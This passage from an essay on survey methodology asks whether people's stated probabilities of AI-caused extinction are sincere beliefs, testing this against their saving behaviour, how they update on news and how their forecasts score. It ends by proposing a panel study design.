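A survey respondent who gives a 15 percent chance of extinction by 2100 implies a chance of less than 3 percent over 13 years, and should turn the bet down. Most people would therefore be right to refuse to bet on extinction, given their own estimates. Someone whose estimate is high enough to accept may still have trouble finding a lender, because the lender has to trust a borrower who expects never to repay.

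Another problem with Cowen's suggestion of betting against the stock market is that the bet pays only if share prices fall while people can still trade and spend the profit. An AI that eventually kills everyone might first make AI companies extremely valuable, so someone who had bet against those companies could go bankrupt years before being proved right.

People also have few useful ways to protect themselves from human extinction, whereas a worker who fears dismissal can look for another job. They can give money or time to preventing it, but one person's contribution will usually change the danger very little. Growiec and Prettner argue that fear of extinction discourages spending on prevention, but they allow that people may still pay for a measure they think will work. So someone may refuse to donate only because they doubt that the charity can reduce the danger.

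People who think AI may cause extinction can also have good reason to save for retirement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent still sees an 85 percent chance of needing a pension. Even at 50 percent, spending everything and ending up poor in old age would be a much worse mistake than dying with unspent savings. The model already accounts for this difference and still implies some cut in saving, but the difference explains why a believer might keep saving most of what they had planned.

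Sincere beliefs in general correlate only weakly with behavior. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.17 across many reviews of earlier studies, with 0.11 for health and 0.07 for the environment. Even a correlation of 0.17 means that beliefs account for only about 3 percent of the variation in behavior. The model predicts a two-point gap in saving for people who say 15 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. So even people who act with perfect consistency on their beliefs about extinction should show a weaker correlation than researchers find for beliefs in general.

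Granados Samayoa and Albarracín propose that a belief affects behavior only if a person draws a conclusion from it about what to do. The belief that vaccination will protect one's family is already about an action. But before the belief that AI may end humanity can change how much a person saves, they have to reason that their pension might be worthless and that they should therefore pay less into it. Most people answering a survey have probably never gone through these steps, and their employer may also deduct the contribution automatically.

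These replies are convincing for someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 or 15 percent. They are less convincing for someone who puts it at 90 percent within ten years and voluntarily locks up money for thirty years. If we accepted them in that case too, no behavior could count as evidence for or against sincerity.

### Whether people change their answers

Researchers can test whether people's stated probabilities respond to news without observing the outcome. Older Americans, for example, lowered their stated chance of living to 75 after a cancer diagnosis. Researchers could similarly test whether people change their stated probability of AI extinction after news about AI.

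One small test is whether people's answers change as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and only 0.07 for the public, which had started lowest. AI had improved a great deal in those nine months. Perhaps the public hadn't heard about the progress, or perhaps their answers reflected a general attitude to technology that the news didn't affect. Asking people what they had heard would help distinguish between these explanations.

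UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which adults read about the rapid development of AI models. These readers predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook and the policies they wanted barely changed. The researchers call such beliefs "stubborn", but people did adjust the forecast that the text was most directly about, which is some evidence that they already had one.

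The newcomers whom Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard changed their answers much more, but a persuasive speaker can convey both evidence and alarm, and either could have caused the change. A better experiment would include news that is just as frightening but has nothing to do with AI. If news of a plane crash changed people's estimates of extinction by AI, that would suggest the estimates partly measure how frightened they are.

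Researchers can also check whether people revise by the right amount. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophe under different speeds of AI progress. If progress up to 2030 was slow, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent, and if it was rapid, at 10 percent. Suppose a survey respondent gives these two answers for extinction and puts the chance of rapid progress at 30 percent, leaving 70 percent for slow progress. Their overall chance should be

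0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent

If news about a new model then raises their chance of rapid progress to 50 percent, their overall figure should rise to 6 percent. Someone who jumps to 30 percent, or doesn't move at all, either isn't treating the number as a probability or has changed their mind about more than the speed of progress. A second set of questions would show which. Researchers can run this test without waiting to see whether extinction happens, and respondents can fail it.

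### A study that could be run

A survey of 6,000 adults could combine most of these ideas. Interviewers would ask the same people three times over eighteen months to give the chance of AI extinction by 2035, 2050 and 2100.

**Answer formats.** At the first interview, people would be randomly assigned to answer in percentages or in odds, and to see examples of common risks, examples of rare ones, or no examples. This would create six groups of 1,000 and separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples, which the Institute's follow-up with college graduates could not do. At the second interview, everyone would use the other format. If people who gave high percentages also gave relatively high odds, their answers would reflect something stable about them, though it could be an attitude rather than a belief. The survey should therefore also ask about something rare that nobody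 dreads, such as the discovery of life on another planet by 2100. If those answers fall as much as the extinction answers when people switch to odds, the cause is difficulty with small numbers rather than fear.

**Resolvable questions.** The same people would forecast about 20 developments in AI over the next six to 24 months, some harmful and some welcome. Half of the people would be paid for accuracy, which is possible here because the answers will become known. Such questions need careful wording. The Institute had asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released. In an earlier survey, the Institute had to discard a question about AI in schools because forecasters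 had understood it in opposite ways.

**Private choices.** With permission, researchers would link the answers to records of voluntary pension contributions, the measure that Lee and colleagues used. Someone who expects everybody to be dead before they turn 67 has no use for money locked up until that age. The comparison should focus on people who expect extinction within ten years. If they make up 9 percent of the sample, or about 540 people, researchers could detect a 3.4-point difference in saving between them and an equal number of similar people. The model implies a larger difference, 5 points, for people who see an even chance of extinction and like steady spending. The survey would also have to measure general anxiety, income and fear of losing one's job.

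One test would measure whether news changes people's answers. Before the third interview, some people would read evidence that AI was advancing faster than expected, others would read something equally frightening but unrelated, and the rest would read nothing. Half of each group would answer immediately and the other half would answer after a month, to show whether any change lasted.

The two views predict different results on several points.

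| Comparison | Belief view | Expressive view |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and unpaid forecasts of harm from AI | Similar | Paid forecasts much lower |
| Extinction answers and other answers about AI | Go with how capable people expect AI to become | Go with how much people dislike AI |
| Saving by people who expect extinction within ten years | Lower, even compared with equally anxious people | No lower than among equally anxious people |
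| Frightening news that has nothing to do with AI | No change | Higher answers |
| Evidence of faster progress in AI | Change by about the amount earlier answers imply | Change depends on how alarming the news is |

Parts of this study already exist. The Institute's panel includes members of the public, repeated interviews and questions whose answers can later be checked, and the Boston and Luxembourg surveys include questions about saving. None of them combines an extinction probability, a scored forecast and a financial record for the same person.

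The payment test would be the easiest to run, but its results would be the hardest to interpret. If paying people for accuracy halved the probabilities they gave for AI accidents, researchers might suspect, but couldn't conclude, that people's unpaid answers about extinction were inflated too. People might exaggerate one risk and not the other, and researchers couldn't check this by paying for accuracy on extinction.
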